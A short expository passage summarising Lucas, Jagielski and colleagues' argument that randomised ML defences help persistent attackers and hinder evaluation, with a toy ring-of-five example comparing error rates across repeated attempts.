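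Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences should avoid randomness where possible if the attacker has full access to the model. They consider an attacker who may make several independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. They report that a randomised defence can be less secure than its deterministic counterpart, and that removing the randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate without weakening it if it really works.

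In the ring of five inputs, giving the attacker repeated attempts can reverse the randomised classifier's advantage. With one attempt, its risk is ½, compared with ⅗ for the deterministic classifier. With two attempts, the chance of at least one error rises to ¾ for the randomised classifier and stays at ⅗ for the deterministic one.
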